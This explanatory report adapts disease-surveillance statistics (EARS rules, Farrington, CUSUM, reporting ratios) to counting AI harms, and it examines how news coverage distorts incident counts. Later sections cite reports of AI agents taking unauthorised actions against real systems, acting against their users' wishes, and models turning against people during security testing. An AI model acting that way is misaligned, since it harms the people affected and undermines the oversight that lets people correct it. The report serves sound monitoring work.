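The bold scores are alarms. For day 14, the C2 baseline is days 5 to 11, which had counts of 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 6 and 4. Their mean is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 10. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.29. Day 14 had a count of 11, so C2 is (11 − 5) / 1.29, or about 4.6.

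C1 never raises an alarm, although posts nearly triple. The rising counts enter its baseline the next day and push up the mean and standard deviation. C2 leaves a two-day gap to reduce this problem, and C3 catches the rise a day earlier than C2 by adding up three days of moderately high scores. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows the same effect in German salmonella reports from 2011. After an outbreak from contaminated sprouts, the C1 threshold was so high that the rule would have missed a smaller outbreak.

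All three rules assume that counts are roughly normally distributed around a steady level and that one day's count does not depend on the day before. Social media posts break each of these assumptions to some degree. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) lists the practical consequences: alarms pile up on busy weekdays, and a seven-day baseline gives an unstable threshold. In the invented series, nine posts are too few for an alarm on day 13 but would have been enough on day 14, only because a 4 replaced a 6 in the baseline.

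Rare categories cause a different problem, which matters because new harms start out rare. If a baseline contains seven zeros, its standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. Software can avoid this by setting a minimum standard deviation, but with a minimum of 0.2, a single post scores 5. For a category that averages one post every ten days, about half of all baselines would contain only zeros, and the rule would raise about 17 false alarms a year. A minimum of 1.0 removes nearly all of these, but four people would then have to post on the same day to trigger an alarm.

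Tokars and colleagues tested several changes to C2 by adding artificial cases to real data from American military clinics and hospital emergency departments. They fixed the alert rate at 1% of days so that no change could look better just by raising more alarms. With a 28-day baseline, a minimum standard deviation of 1.0 and an adjustment for total visits, the rule detected 79% of the added cases in the military data, up from 41%. Separating weekdays from weekends raised this to 82%. In the emergency department data, the best version detected 65%, up from 40%.

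### Comparing with past years

Influenza rises every winter, and a rule with a memory of nine days will treat the start of each season as a surprise. The Farrington method, which Salmon and colleagues describe as the method of choice at European public health institutes, instead fits a regression to several years of weekly counts:

**log μ(t) = α + βt + season(t)**

Here μ(t) is the expected count in week t, β captures a long-term trend, and season(t) takes one of ten values depending on the time of year. The method assumes the variance is φ × μ, where φ is at least 1, because cases tend to cluster and so vary more than they would by chance alone. It gives less weight to past outbreaks so they do not inflate the baseline. The improved version also leaves out the latest 26 weeks, in case an outbreak is already under way.

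From μ and φ, the software calculates an upper limit U that the count should rarely exceed. The score for an observed count y is:

**X = (y − μ) / (U − μ)**

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. If the model predicts 20 cases with an upper limit of 32, a count of 35 has a score of (35 − 20)/(32 − 20), or 1.25.

The Welsh flu study used this method on tweets. Drakesmith and colleagues set the limit so that 5% of ordinary weeks would exceed it, which means two or three false alarms a year even if the model is right. Their tweet alarms came in two runs of three consecutive weeks, which chance alone is less likely to produce. But they caution that the method suits only illnesses with a seasonal pattern and detects only increases relative to earlier years.

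### Adding up small excesses

The rules so far mostly judge one day or week at a time, so they are poor at noticing a small rise that persists. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps a running total of the excess. The standard form, as given in *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, is equivalent to:

**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (Y(t) − μ) / σ − k)**

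The expected daily count is μ, the standard deviation is σ, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Suppose that μ is 5, σ is 1.3, k is 0.5 and the alarm level is 4. If posts settle at seven a day, the CUSUM gains about 1.04 each day and raises an alarm on the fourth day. A three-standard-deviation rule with the same fixed baseline never raises one, because its threshold is nine posts a day.

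But errors in the baseline add up too. If the normal level has drifted from five to six posts and nobody has updated μ, the total grows by about 0.27 a day, causing a false alarm in about two weeks.

Salmon and colleagues describe a version that combines the running total with a seasonal regression. Each week it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely the count is under a raised level than under the normal one. When it was set to detect a doubling in German salmonella cases, with an alarm threshold of 4, it had less than a 10% chance of a false alarm within a year. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* describes a much simpler Australian CUSUM that started with one month of past data. It used the count from the same weekday of the previous week as the expected count, which made it noisier but accounted for weekday patterns.

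A scan statistic does not fix the length of the rise in advance. It tries many groups and time windows, and reports the one that stands out most. The score is the one that MUSES uses to rank clusters of hospital patients, C × ln(C / B) + B − C, where C is the observed count and B the expected one. For the invented chatbot series, with five posts a day expected and day 16 as the latest day, it gives:

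| Window | Observed | Expected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 16 only | 14 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Days 14–16 | 37 | 15 | 11.4 |
| Days 13–16 | 46 | 20 | 12.3 |
| Days 12–16 | 54 | 25 | **12.6** |
| Days 11–16 | 58 | 30 | 10.2 |

The window starting on day 12, when the rise began, has the highest score, so the scan also shows when the change started. The formula assumes that posts arrive independently at a known average rate (a Poisson distribution), which is a poor fit when people copy each other. Disease scans usually search neighbouring places as well as dates. Chatbot faults don't cluster by place, so an AI monitor would have to scan groups such as product, version, language or type of advice instead.

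### What it costs to watch 47 categories

The Reddit taxonomy has 47 subcategories. A monitor that checked each one daily would make 17,155 comparisons a year (47 × 365), so even a small chance of a false alarm on each comparison could produce many false alarms.

For a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, the chance of exceeding three standard deviations is 0.135%. That gives 23 false alarms a year. C2 knows neither number and estimates both from seven days. The score then follows a wider curve, because a baseline that happens to be quiet and even makes an ordinary day look extreme. For n baseline days, dividing the score by the square root of 1 + 1/n gives a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the chance of a false alarm follows from that:

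| Baseline | Chance of a false alarm per comparison | False alarms a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known exactly | 0.135% | 23 |
| Estimated from 28 days | 0.33% | 56 |
| Estimated from 7 days | 1.55% | 265 |

The underlying problem, as Salmon and colleagues write, is that the EARS rules lack a proper prediction interval. The calculation assumes that daily counts are normal and independent, with no trend or weekly pattern, which makes the rule look better than it is. The categories need not be independent, because the expected total number of alarms is the same either way. But one burst of posts can fall under several categories, so the alarms would tend to come in clusters.

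Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. To get back to 23 false alarms a year with a seven-day baseline, C2 would need a threshold of about 5.2 standard deviations. The highest score in the invented series is 4.6, so C2 would not have raised an alarm even on day 16, when posts were nearly three times their usual level.

Noufaily and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data resembling England's daily health records, with weekday patterns, holidays and flu-like seasonal surges. They added short artificial outbreaks and measured specificity, the share of days outside those outbreaks on which a rule raised no alarm. RAMMIE in the table is a regression method that England's public health agency designed for daily counts.

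| Rule | Average specificity | False-alarm days a year in one series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farrington (improved) | 98.1% | 7 |
| RAMMIE | 95.3% | 17 |
| C1 | 92.2% | 28 |
| C2 | 83.4% | 61 |
| C3 | 81.2% | 69 |

In this test, C2's false alarm rate was much higher than the theoretical 1.55%. The test ran the EARS rules on seven-day running totals. Neighbouring totals share six days of data, so they vary too little and the standard deviation is underestimated. The test also counted alarms during seasonal surges as false. The Farrington method raised the fewest false alarms but missed more of the small outbreaks, and RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two or three days earlier than Farrington. C1 and C2 were about as fast as RAMMIE, and faster on the smallest outbreaks.

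At the time, England's agency was analysing over 12,000 such series every day. If its simulated error rate held for all of them, RAMMIE would have raised more than 500 false alarms a day. The agency could work with that many only because it put the alarms through a risk assessment and then acted on a small proportion.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control has measured the same burden on social media. Its tool epitweetr runs a modified EARS rule on tweets, separately for each topic and each country or larger region. *Epitweetr* (Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool, tracking 70 topics over six weeks in autumn 2020, produced 11,313 alerts, or about 365 per working day. Staff dismissed most of them after looking at the topic, the place and the most common words. They investigated 448 and confirmed 334 as real events, so overall precision was 3.0%,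 though it could be somewhat higher if the dismissed alerts included real events. Precision among the investigated alerts was 75%, which suggests that a quick human check removes most of the false ones. A monitor for AI harms would need people to do that check every day.

We can apply the same rules to news counts. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applied C2 and four other methods to the daily number of articles about each disease in each country. The researchers tuned the thresholds by hand on five training series. A monitor for AI harms could tune its thresholds this way only if it had a record of past surges that turned out to reflect real harms.

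### Why AI baselines are harder

The Farrington method works best with five years of history, but ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. Most people who now let AI agents run commands on their computers have done so for about a year. There is also no reason to expect wrong doses to peak every winter.

Use has also grown quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users of conversational AI rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, or roughly 9% a month. This growth has little effect on C2, because the expected count rises by only about 2% between the middle of its baseline and the day it tests. But the number of users would almost triple between one week and the same week a year later, which would distort a year-on-year comparison. A CUSUM with a fixed mean would start to raise false alarms within a couple of months. Lengthening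 the baseline makes the expected count steadier and so reduces the many false alarms that a short baseline produces, but the count then soon goes out of date.

The hardest problem is that a company can change a product's behaviour in one day. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October 2025. On deliberately difficult tests, the share of unacceptable answers about self-harm instructions fell from 19.5% to 11.0%. For conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, it fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. The rate of made-up answers on a set of factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. After a single update, analysts may therefore need to lower the baseline for one category and raise it for another.

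Suppose a monitor had used August and September as its baseline for complaints about self-harm answers. If a later update undid half of the October improvement, complaints could rise sharply and still stay below the old threshold. Restarting the baseline at every release avoids this, but C2 needs nine days of data before it can test anything, so it could not detect an overnight fault like the painkiller error in the first nine days after an update, while the fault was causing harm. The monitor could keep the old version's counts for comparison, but it would then have to work out whether complaints rose because the product got worse or because people talk more about a product after any launch.

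### Dividing by total posts or by use

If the problem is that everything about AI is growing, an obvious correction is to watch a share instead of a count. Tokars and colleagues do this for hospital visits with a formula that works equally well for posts:

**Expected relevant posts today = total posts today × (relevant posts in baseline / total posts in baseline)**

In the invented series, the seven-day baseline for day 14 contained 35 posts about wrong doses. If people wrote 70,000 posts about the chatbot in those seven days, 0.05% of them were about wrong doses. At that rate, a normal day with 10,000 posts would include about five on wrong doses, so 11 would be unusually high. But if a new version came out on day 14 and the total jumped to 20,000 posts, the expected number would be ten, and 11 would be unremarkable.

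This adjustment helps more when the total varies more. With a seven-day baseline and a minimum standard deviation of 1.0, it raised detection in the military data from 52% to 71%. Most of that data came from outpatient clinics, where visits nearly stop at weekends. In the emergency departments, which are about equally busy every day, detection rose only from 50% to 54%. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that New York researchers tried the same set of changes and kept this adjustment and the higher minimum standard deviation. The number of posts about AI varies widely from day to day, so it probably behaves more like visits to the military clinics.

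Harm depends on how much people use AI systems, though, and the total number of posts only measures how much they talk about them. The Loss of Control Observatory's comparison with two broader counts of posts had this weakness, since neither count showed how many more people were running agents. A serious harm can also be harder to detect this way, because the outcry adds thousands of posts to the total and lowers the share that describe new cases.

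Sometimes nobody has recorded the denominator needed to interpret a rise. German reports of campylobacter, a gut infection, rose in 2011 during an unrelated outbreak of a dangerous strain of E. coli. Salmon and colleagues attributed the rise to more testing rather than more illness. Dividing the positive results by the number of tests would have settled the question, but the German system recorded only positive results. People monitoring AI harms face a similar gap, because harms that nobody posts about leave no record.

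### Comparing products with each other

Drug safety agencies have long worked from voluntary reports without knowing how many patients took each drug. One of their main tools is disproportionality analysis, which needs no estimate of that number because it tests whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

Suppose a monitor has collected 4,000 complaints about chatbots in a month, again with invented numbers:

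| | Wrong dose | Any other complaint | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 30 (a) | 570 (b) | 600 |
| All other chatbots | 40 (c) | 3,360 (d) | 3,400 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

**PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 600) / (40 / 3,400) = 5.0% / 1.18% = 4.25**

Wrong doses are about four times as common among complaints about chatbot A as among complaints about its rivals. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 6.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common screening rule in drug safety requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The complaint data easily meet all three criteria, with a chi-squared of 43.

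If chatbot A's user base doubles, or its users become twice as likely to complain about everything, both a and b double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore works well for products that grow at different speeds. It does not correct for a news story about wrong doses from chatbot A, which would raise only a.

The ratio can also move for reasons unrelated to doses. If an outage brings 600 extra complaints about chatbot A, the share of its complaints that concern wrong doses halves and the PRR drops to about 2.1. If every chatbot develops the same fault, the ratio stays near 1 while people are being harmed. This is a bigger risk for AI than for medicines. A drug database compares each product with thousands of others, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT alone still had about 60% of chatbot users at the end of 2025. Many smaller products also run on a few companies'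 models, so a fault in one model would affect both the product being checked and those it is compared with.

A monitor could instead compare a new version of a product with the version before it. This would suit the painkiller error, which begins with an update, and would avoid some of the differences between one company's users and another's. The monitor would need to know which version each person had used, but could infer this from release dates when a company moves everyone over at once.

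Disproportionality analysis still has the problem of multiple comparisons. Checking 47 categories for ten products produces 470 ratios, and some will look high by chance. Analysts also can't tell from a high ratio how many people were harmed, or whether the product harms a larger share of its users than its rivals do.

### Estimating exposure directly

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each has grown. They call a harm "escalating" if exposure and the rate of harm both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but the rate falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but the rate rises, and "receding" if both fall. A harm is "unclassifiable" if the data do not establish either direction.

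Their main case is the earlier one about US users who seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated the totals in three steps:

1. They multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by the share who live in the United States, then scaled up for other chatbots using web traffic. This gave the growth from 34 million to 243 million weekly users.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, a figure that OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
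3. They multiplied each month's conversations by an assumed share of undesired responses: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million undesired conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

**Change in the rate = (4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) = 1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56**

The rate per conversation therefore fell by almost half.

The uncertainty calculation treats each of the four totals as a range. It assumes with 95% confidence that harm is within a factor of two of the estimate and exposure is within a factor of 1.5. The software draws random values from these ranges many times and counts how often each label applies. With the published equations and the rounded totals, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 13.5%. The remaining 4% or so are too close to call.

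The published weights are more cautious because the method then subtracts the chance of a rise from the chance of a fall. It treats only the difference, about 69%, as classifiable and divides it between the mitigating and escalating labels in proportion to their probabilities. This gives 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable. These weights are no longer the plain probability of each outcome, so they are best read as a confidence score.

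**Testing the assumptions.** Step 3 calculates harm from exposure, so an error in the number of users cancels out of the rate. But the software samples harm and exposure independently, as if each had its own evidence, which makes the trend in the rate look more dependent on user numbers than it is.

The assumed percentages come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations could therefore be far too high. The trend is more robust, since it would still hold if ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years.

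The size of the improvement is also in doubt. A drop from 60% to 8% means 87% fewer undesired responses. When clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on 630 difficult responses about self-harm and suicide, they found only 52% fewer. Part of the gap probably comes from the assumed improvement in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Futurism reports a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. This difference could be due to chance, but the test shows no sign of a two-thirds fall in harmful answers. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its October update.

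The table assumes that there was no improvement in August and that the October model was 52% better than GPT-4o. The share of conversations in each period comes from interpolating estimated user numbers.

| Period in 2025 | Share of the year's conversations | Undesired share, original assumption | Undesired share, alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–July | 44% | 60% | 60% |
| August–September | 20% | 20% | 60% |
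| October–December | 36% | 8% | 29% |
| Whole year | 100% | 33% | 49% |

The rate still falls from 60% in 2024, but by about a fifth instead of almost half, and the number of harmful conversations rises to nearly 6 million. With these inputs, the same software would give about 72% unclassifiable and 18% mitigating. The label therefore depends on two or three assumed percentages from one company.

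Other companies' chatbots, which had roughly a third of users in 2025, may not have improved as ChatGPT did. If they had not improved at all, the original 33% would become about 42%. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers, who account for most of the widely reported deaths, and that a national average can hide what happens to teenagers.

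The method has better data for self-driving cars, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is based on the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either one alone gives a rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still lower than in 2024. The published weight for "mitigating" is 91%.

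None of this would have given early warning. The comparison covers whole calendar years, so a harm that rose sharply in spring and faded by autumn could look like no change. An analyst must also define the harm before estimating anything. Mengesha and colleagues state that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

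## How attention and media bias distort the counts

Dividing a count by exposure corrects for growing use but not for a change in reporting propensity, which doubled the count in the invented painkiller example while the danger fell. News coverage can change reporting propensity within a day. It also influences which harms reach the news-based databases, and it often leads several monitors to count the same material.

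### Coverage makes people report more

News coverage makes people more likely to post about a harm and the pipeline more likely to catch their posts. For example, a user who took the wrong dose, fell ill and blamed a stomach bug may check their chat history after reading a newspaper story about chatbots and painkillers, and realise what happened. They may also decide that strangers would now be interested. They have also seen what a convincing post looks like, with a screenshot and the chatbot's name in the first line. A post like that passes a keyword search that a vaguer complaint would fail.

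The new posts then give journalists more to write about. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a similar loop for beliefs. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall an example, so each public mention makes the risk seem more plausible and prompts further mentions. Some people join in because they take other people's alarm as evidence, and others because they fear looking callous if they express doubt. An attention cascade is the equivalent loop for reports. Coverage prompts more people to notice, post about and cover the same thing, and all of their reports can be true.

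Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of this effect, though weaker evidence for it than its reputation suggests. The service, launched in 2008, used the volume of certain searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the service's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, the estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Google attributed the error to healthy people searching for flu because of heavy news coverage of a severe flu season.

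Lazer and colleagues accept that news coverage may have contributed, but coverage from one winter cannot explain errors that lasted two years. They think Google's changes to its search page are a likelier cause. Google had started to suggest related searches, and to offer possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. These changes probably led the same number of sick people to make more flu searches. X and Reddit also change what they recommend and how people post, so a monitor needs to record those changes as well as news coverage.

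In the same analysis, a projection from the CDC's older figures had a smaller average error (0.31 percentage points) than Google's estimates (0.49). Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The distorted count was still useful because a slower, more reliable series could correct it, but monitors of AI harms have no such series.

Reports about thyroid tablets show the effect of publicity more clearly. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in New Zealand. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) reports that the country had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in about 18 months. *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012) compares reports from the months before and after television bulletins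 about the drug. Reports of symptoms that the bulletins had mentioned rose more than reports of other symptoms, a difference the new ingredients can't explain. Some viewers may have developed real symptoms because they expected them. The same could happen with psychological harms from AI, but not with harms such as deleted files.

France had a larger episode after Merck changed the formula of Levothyrox in spring 2017. About three million people there took the drug. An online petition and intense media coverage followed that summer, and by the end of November the French medicines agency had recorded about 17,000 reports, from roughly 0.75% of patients. The types of side effect were the same as with the old formula. A later study of health insurance records for more than two million patients found no increase in serious illness, although patients had visited doctors more often. The insurance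 records were a better test because they did not depend on patients deciding to file reports.

In the Loss of Control Observatory's data from X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the share of screened posts scoring at least 5 rose from 0.2% in the first month to 0.6% in the last. Attention could have produced this rise without any change in the agents if users had learned from viral posts to include clear screenshots.

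### A big story can crowd out others

Newsrooms have a limited number of reporters, so counts from a news-based monitor also depend on when journalists are working and what else they are covering. *Quantifying the effect of media limitations on outbreak data* (Scales, Zelenev and Brownstein, 2013) measured both effects in HealthMap's English-language alerts from June 2008 to May 2011, analysing its two news feeds separately.

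| Change in outbreak events | Google News | Moreover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, compared with Tuesday | −14.7% | −9.2% |
| Saturday, compared with Tuesday | −58.3% | −39.8% |
| Sunday, compared with Tuesday | −65.9% | −46.6% |
| US Thanksgiving week, compared with an average week | −33.6% | −41.1% |

Outbreaks continue through weekends, so nearly all of the weekend drop in alerts must come from reporting. Scales and colleagues attribute it to newsroom staffing. But health departments probably make fewer announcements at weekends too, and the data include only alerts to which HealthMap's curators had assigned a precise location. The figures therefore do not show how much of the drop comes from newsroom staffing.

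The weekly pattern makes simple alarm rules less sensitive. Suppose a news count is 100 on a normal Tuesday and follows the Google News pattern exactly for the rest of the week. Its seven-day mean is 81, and the weekday pattern alone gives it a standard deviation of about 30. A three-standard-deviation rule would raise an alarm only at about 172, which is 72% above normal for a Tuesday and five times normal for a Sunday.

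Scales and colleagues tested crowding out by checking whether a rise in alerts about one disease preceded a fall in alerts about others. For influenza, which included swine flu, the Google News feed gave:

**% change in other disease events ≈ −0.08 × % change in influenza events the week before**

A 50% increase in flu events was therefore associated with a 4% decline in other events. The effect is small, but a pandemic can raise flu coverage by far more than 50%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold rise, other events would fall by about 17% (10^−0.08 ≈ 0.83), with a plausible range of 7% to 22%. The study did not test this extrapolation.

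The evidence for crowding out is also patchy. Scales and colleagues report it only for Google News. In the Moreover feed, the initial drop was larger but was followed by an apparent rebound, and the model's errors still contained a pattern that the model should have removed. Bird flu, cholera and foodborne illness did not crowd out other coverage in either feed. The researchers call the overall impact of editorial bias "limited". Someone running a news monitor would gain more from correcting for weekends than for crowding out.

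The topics of AI news have shifted in ways that could hide harms for years. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the reports in AIID by their wording. In 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent groups. Reports about self-driving cars kept increasing after that, while reports about robots fell sharply. By 2019 journalists were writing more about wider social harms, such as predictive policing, and from 2023 about ChatGPT and deepfakes.

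Chen and colleagues think the fall in robot reports suggests that journalists shifted their focus. Factories were installing more robots at the time, so accidents probably did not fall as much as the reports did. It is unclear whether the other stories displaced the robot stories or editors lost interest. The way AIID collects reports can also create a false trend. Its reports dipped in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection.

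Researchers could fairly easily run a test like the HealthMap one on AIM, by checking whether a surge of entries about AI agents precedes a fall in entries about other topics, such as hiring software or medical advice.

### Newsworthy harms are an unusual sample

Journalists select harms within a topic as well as choosing between topics. Suppose the painkiller error affects 1,000 people, with invented chances that a newspaper covers each case:

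| Outcome | People | Chance of coverage | Expected cases in the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Hospital stay | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Mild illness | 979 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Deaths are 0.1% of the cases but 45% of those in the news. If a partial fix prevented half the mild illnesses, the expected news count would fall only from 2.0 to 1.95. A monitor that relied on news would miss this improvement for almost 500 people, or a deterioration of the same size.

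Rodde, Hammami and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news*, measured selection of this kind for animal diseases. They reused the bird flu data of Valentin and colleagues, which link 199 outbreaks to 212 sources of information, including press agencies, laboratories and veterinary authorities. Only 969 of the 42,188 possible pairings of a source with an outbreak occurred, or 2.3%. Their model estimated how features of an outbreak changed the odds of such a pairing:

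| Feature of the outbreak | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| In the Americas, compared with the reference region | 9.95 |
| In South-East Asia, compared with the reference region | 2.89 |
| In Europe, compared with the reference region | 2.57 |
| In a country with English as an official language | 1.76 |
| In wild birds, compared with domestic birds | 1.67 |

An odds ratio of 1.76 would raise a 2% chance of a pairing to about 3.5%. This bias is moderate for any single source, but it adds up across 212 sources.

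The language effect may not be general, because language dropped out of Rodde and colleagues' model for African swine fever. The result for wild birds also fits poorly with the idea that the most damaging events get the most coverage, since poultry outbreaks do more direct damage to farmers. But the study probably understates how selectively the news covers outbreaks, because it included only outbreaks that had reached the news at least once.

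Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that AIID contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. Part of the gap exists because AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm, and many of the Observatory's cases are minor. But incidents with no obvious victim, such as a deleted database, are also less likely to make the news.

OECD analysts examined selection over time in AIM's trends paper. The monthly average of reported incidents rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, and *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar 2025 figure of about 330. However, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD's summary on AIM's front page.

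If incidents' share of AI news fell over the same period, AI news as a whole must have grown even faster than incidents, which increased 3.5-fold. Neither trend measures danger, because the monthly count can rise when journalists pay more attention to AI, and the share can fall when they write more about stock prices and product launches. The comparison also spans November 2024, when AIM changed its method and its definition of an incident.

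The trends paper describes each of its 14 themes' share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline while the number of reports about it grows. For example, a theme that fell from 20% of incidents in 2022 to 10% in 2025 would still have grown from about 18 reports a month to 32. The paper is a good guide to which subjects the media favour, but other data are needed to show which harms are growing.

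### Monitors that count each other's results

Agreement between two sources confirms a report only if the sources are independent, and surveillance systems draw heavily on each other. HealthMap takes in emails from ProMED, so an outbreak that appears in both may come from a single report. In the bird flu data of Rodde and colleagues, the source with the most links was the World Organisation for Animal Health, with 140 links to the 199 outbreaks. Much of the news therefore repeated official notifications and could not independently confirm them.

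An AIM entry from 29 August 2026 shows the same problem with AI incidents. It reached the database in four steps:

1. Users posted on X about AI systems that had acted against their wishes.
2. The Observatory counted more than 300 such incidents for July and gave its findings to *The Guardian*.
3. Other outlets ran their own versions, among them The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).
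4. AIM's software read the coverage and logged it as an AI incident under the title "Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns".

AIM now has one entry that stands for about 300 events, most of them harmless or minor. If AIM or AIID already had entries for some of those events, anyone who adds the databases together will count them again. Someone who compares monthly totals may also take AIM's total as confirmation of the rise on X, when the AIM entry exists only because of the count from X.

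The entry's labels are also doubtful. The AI-generated explanation on the OECD page refers to "injury to persons via cyberattacks" and the disruption of digital infrastructure, but the Observatory had stressed that most of its incidents caused no significant harm. The cyberattacks probably come from a different part of the coverage. For example, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives the Observatory's count and then describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted against people and organisations during security testing. AIM's software seems to have merged the Observatory's incidents with those from the security testing.

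A database could prevent most of this by recording each report's original source and putting statistics about incidents in a separate category. Analysts could then exclude entries that trace back to another monitor before comparing totals.

### The doubling in July 2026

Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the Observatory's July count as 306 incidents, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 for June. If people posted independently, a monthly count of 158 would normally vary by about 25 in either direction, so chance can't explain the rise.

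The count rose from an average of 5.3 incidents a day in June to 9.9 in July, but this only returned it to its earlier level. It had averaged 10.0 a day between 9 February and 12 March before falling by almost half. July may still hold the record for a calendar month, because the earlier period was 32 days long and ran across two months.

July was also a month of heavy news about AI agents. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, describes several separate cases that had come to light within a few weeks, in which models took unauthorised actions against real systems. Three explanations for the rise make different predictions:

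| Explanation | What the data should show | Data that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More harm per task | The rise starts with a new release and is concentrated in the products that changed | The product, version and date of each incident, and company logs |
| More use | Incidents rise in step with the number of tasks, and the rate per task stays flat | Companies' counts of agent sessions |
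| More posting | The rise follows news stories, includes old events and unchanged products, and fades with the coverage | Event dates, mentions of the news in posts, and private support tickets |

Support tickets are a useful check on post counts because a customer who wants lost files back has a reason to contact the company whatever is in the news. If posts doubled and tickets stayed level, the best explanation would be that people had become more likely to post about incidents. If both doubled, either the system was causing harm more often per session or people were using it more, and session counts could show which.

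Even without these data, steady growth in use does not explain daily averages that fell and then recovered. Total use of AI agents is unlikely to have halved between March and June and then doubled within a month. Use of a single product can change that fast, for instance if a company withdraws a model and later restores it, so a breakdown by product would help.

More posting fits the pattern better, because both peaks coincided with intense public interest in agents, first over OpenClaw in late winter and then over the security incidents in July. A faulty release could also explain the July peak. The Observatory says its figures depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems openly, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

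Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that a growing share of incidents received a higher severity rating. If publicity had merely encouraged people to post about trivial cases, that share should have fallen. But the Observatory's published scoring rules also reward good evidence, so the same behaviour would score higher if users had learned to post full transcripts. The Observatory could check whether this explains the rise by rating the evidence and the behaviour separately.

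A fourth possibility, and the easiest for the Observatory to rule out, is a change in the pipeline. New search terms, a different scoring model or a change in X's data access could each raise the count. The Observatory could check whether any of them did by running June's and July's posts through one fixed version of the software.

### How much the corrections can fix

Discarding awareness posts and merging retellings removes the most obvious effect of a news story on the counts, as the flu classifiers showed. The counts still include genuine first-hand accounts that people would not have written without the coverage.

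**Event dates.** A monitor can file each incident under the day it happened instead of the day someone posted about it. Suppose the Observatory had dated its June and July incidents and found the following (the split is invented, the totals are real):

| | Posted in June | Posted in July | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happened before June | 38 | 36 | 74 |
| Happened in June | 120 | 70 | 190 |
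| Happened in July | – | 200 | 200 |
| All incidents | 158 | 306 | 464 |

The number of incidents nearly doubled from June to July when counted by posting date, but rose only from 190 to 200 when counted by event date. July's event-date total is incomplete because people will still be posting about July incidents in August. Counting only incidents that people posted about in the month they happened is fairer because it allows the same delay for both months. That count rose by two thirds, from 120 in June to 200 in July.

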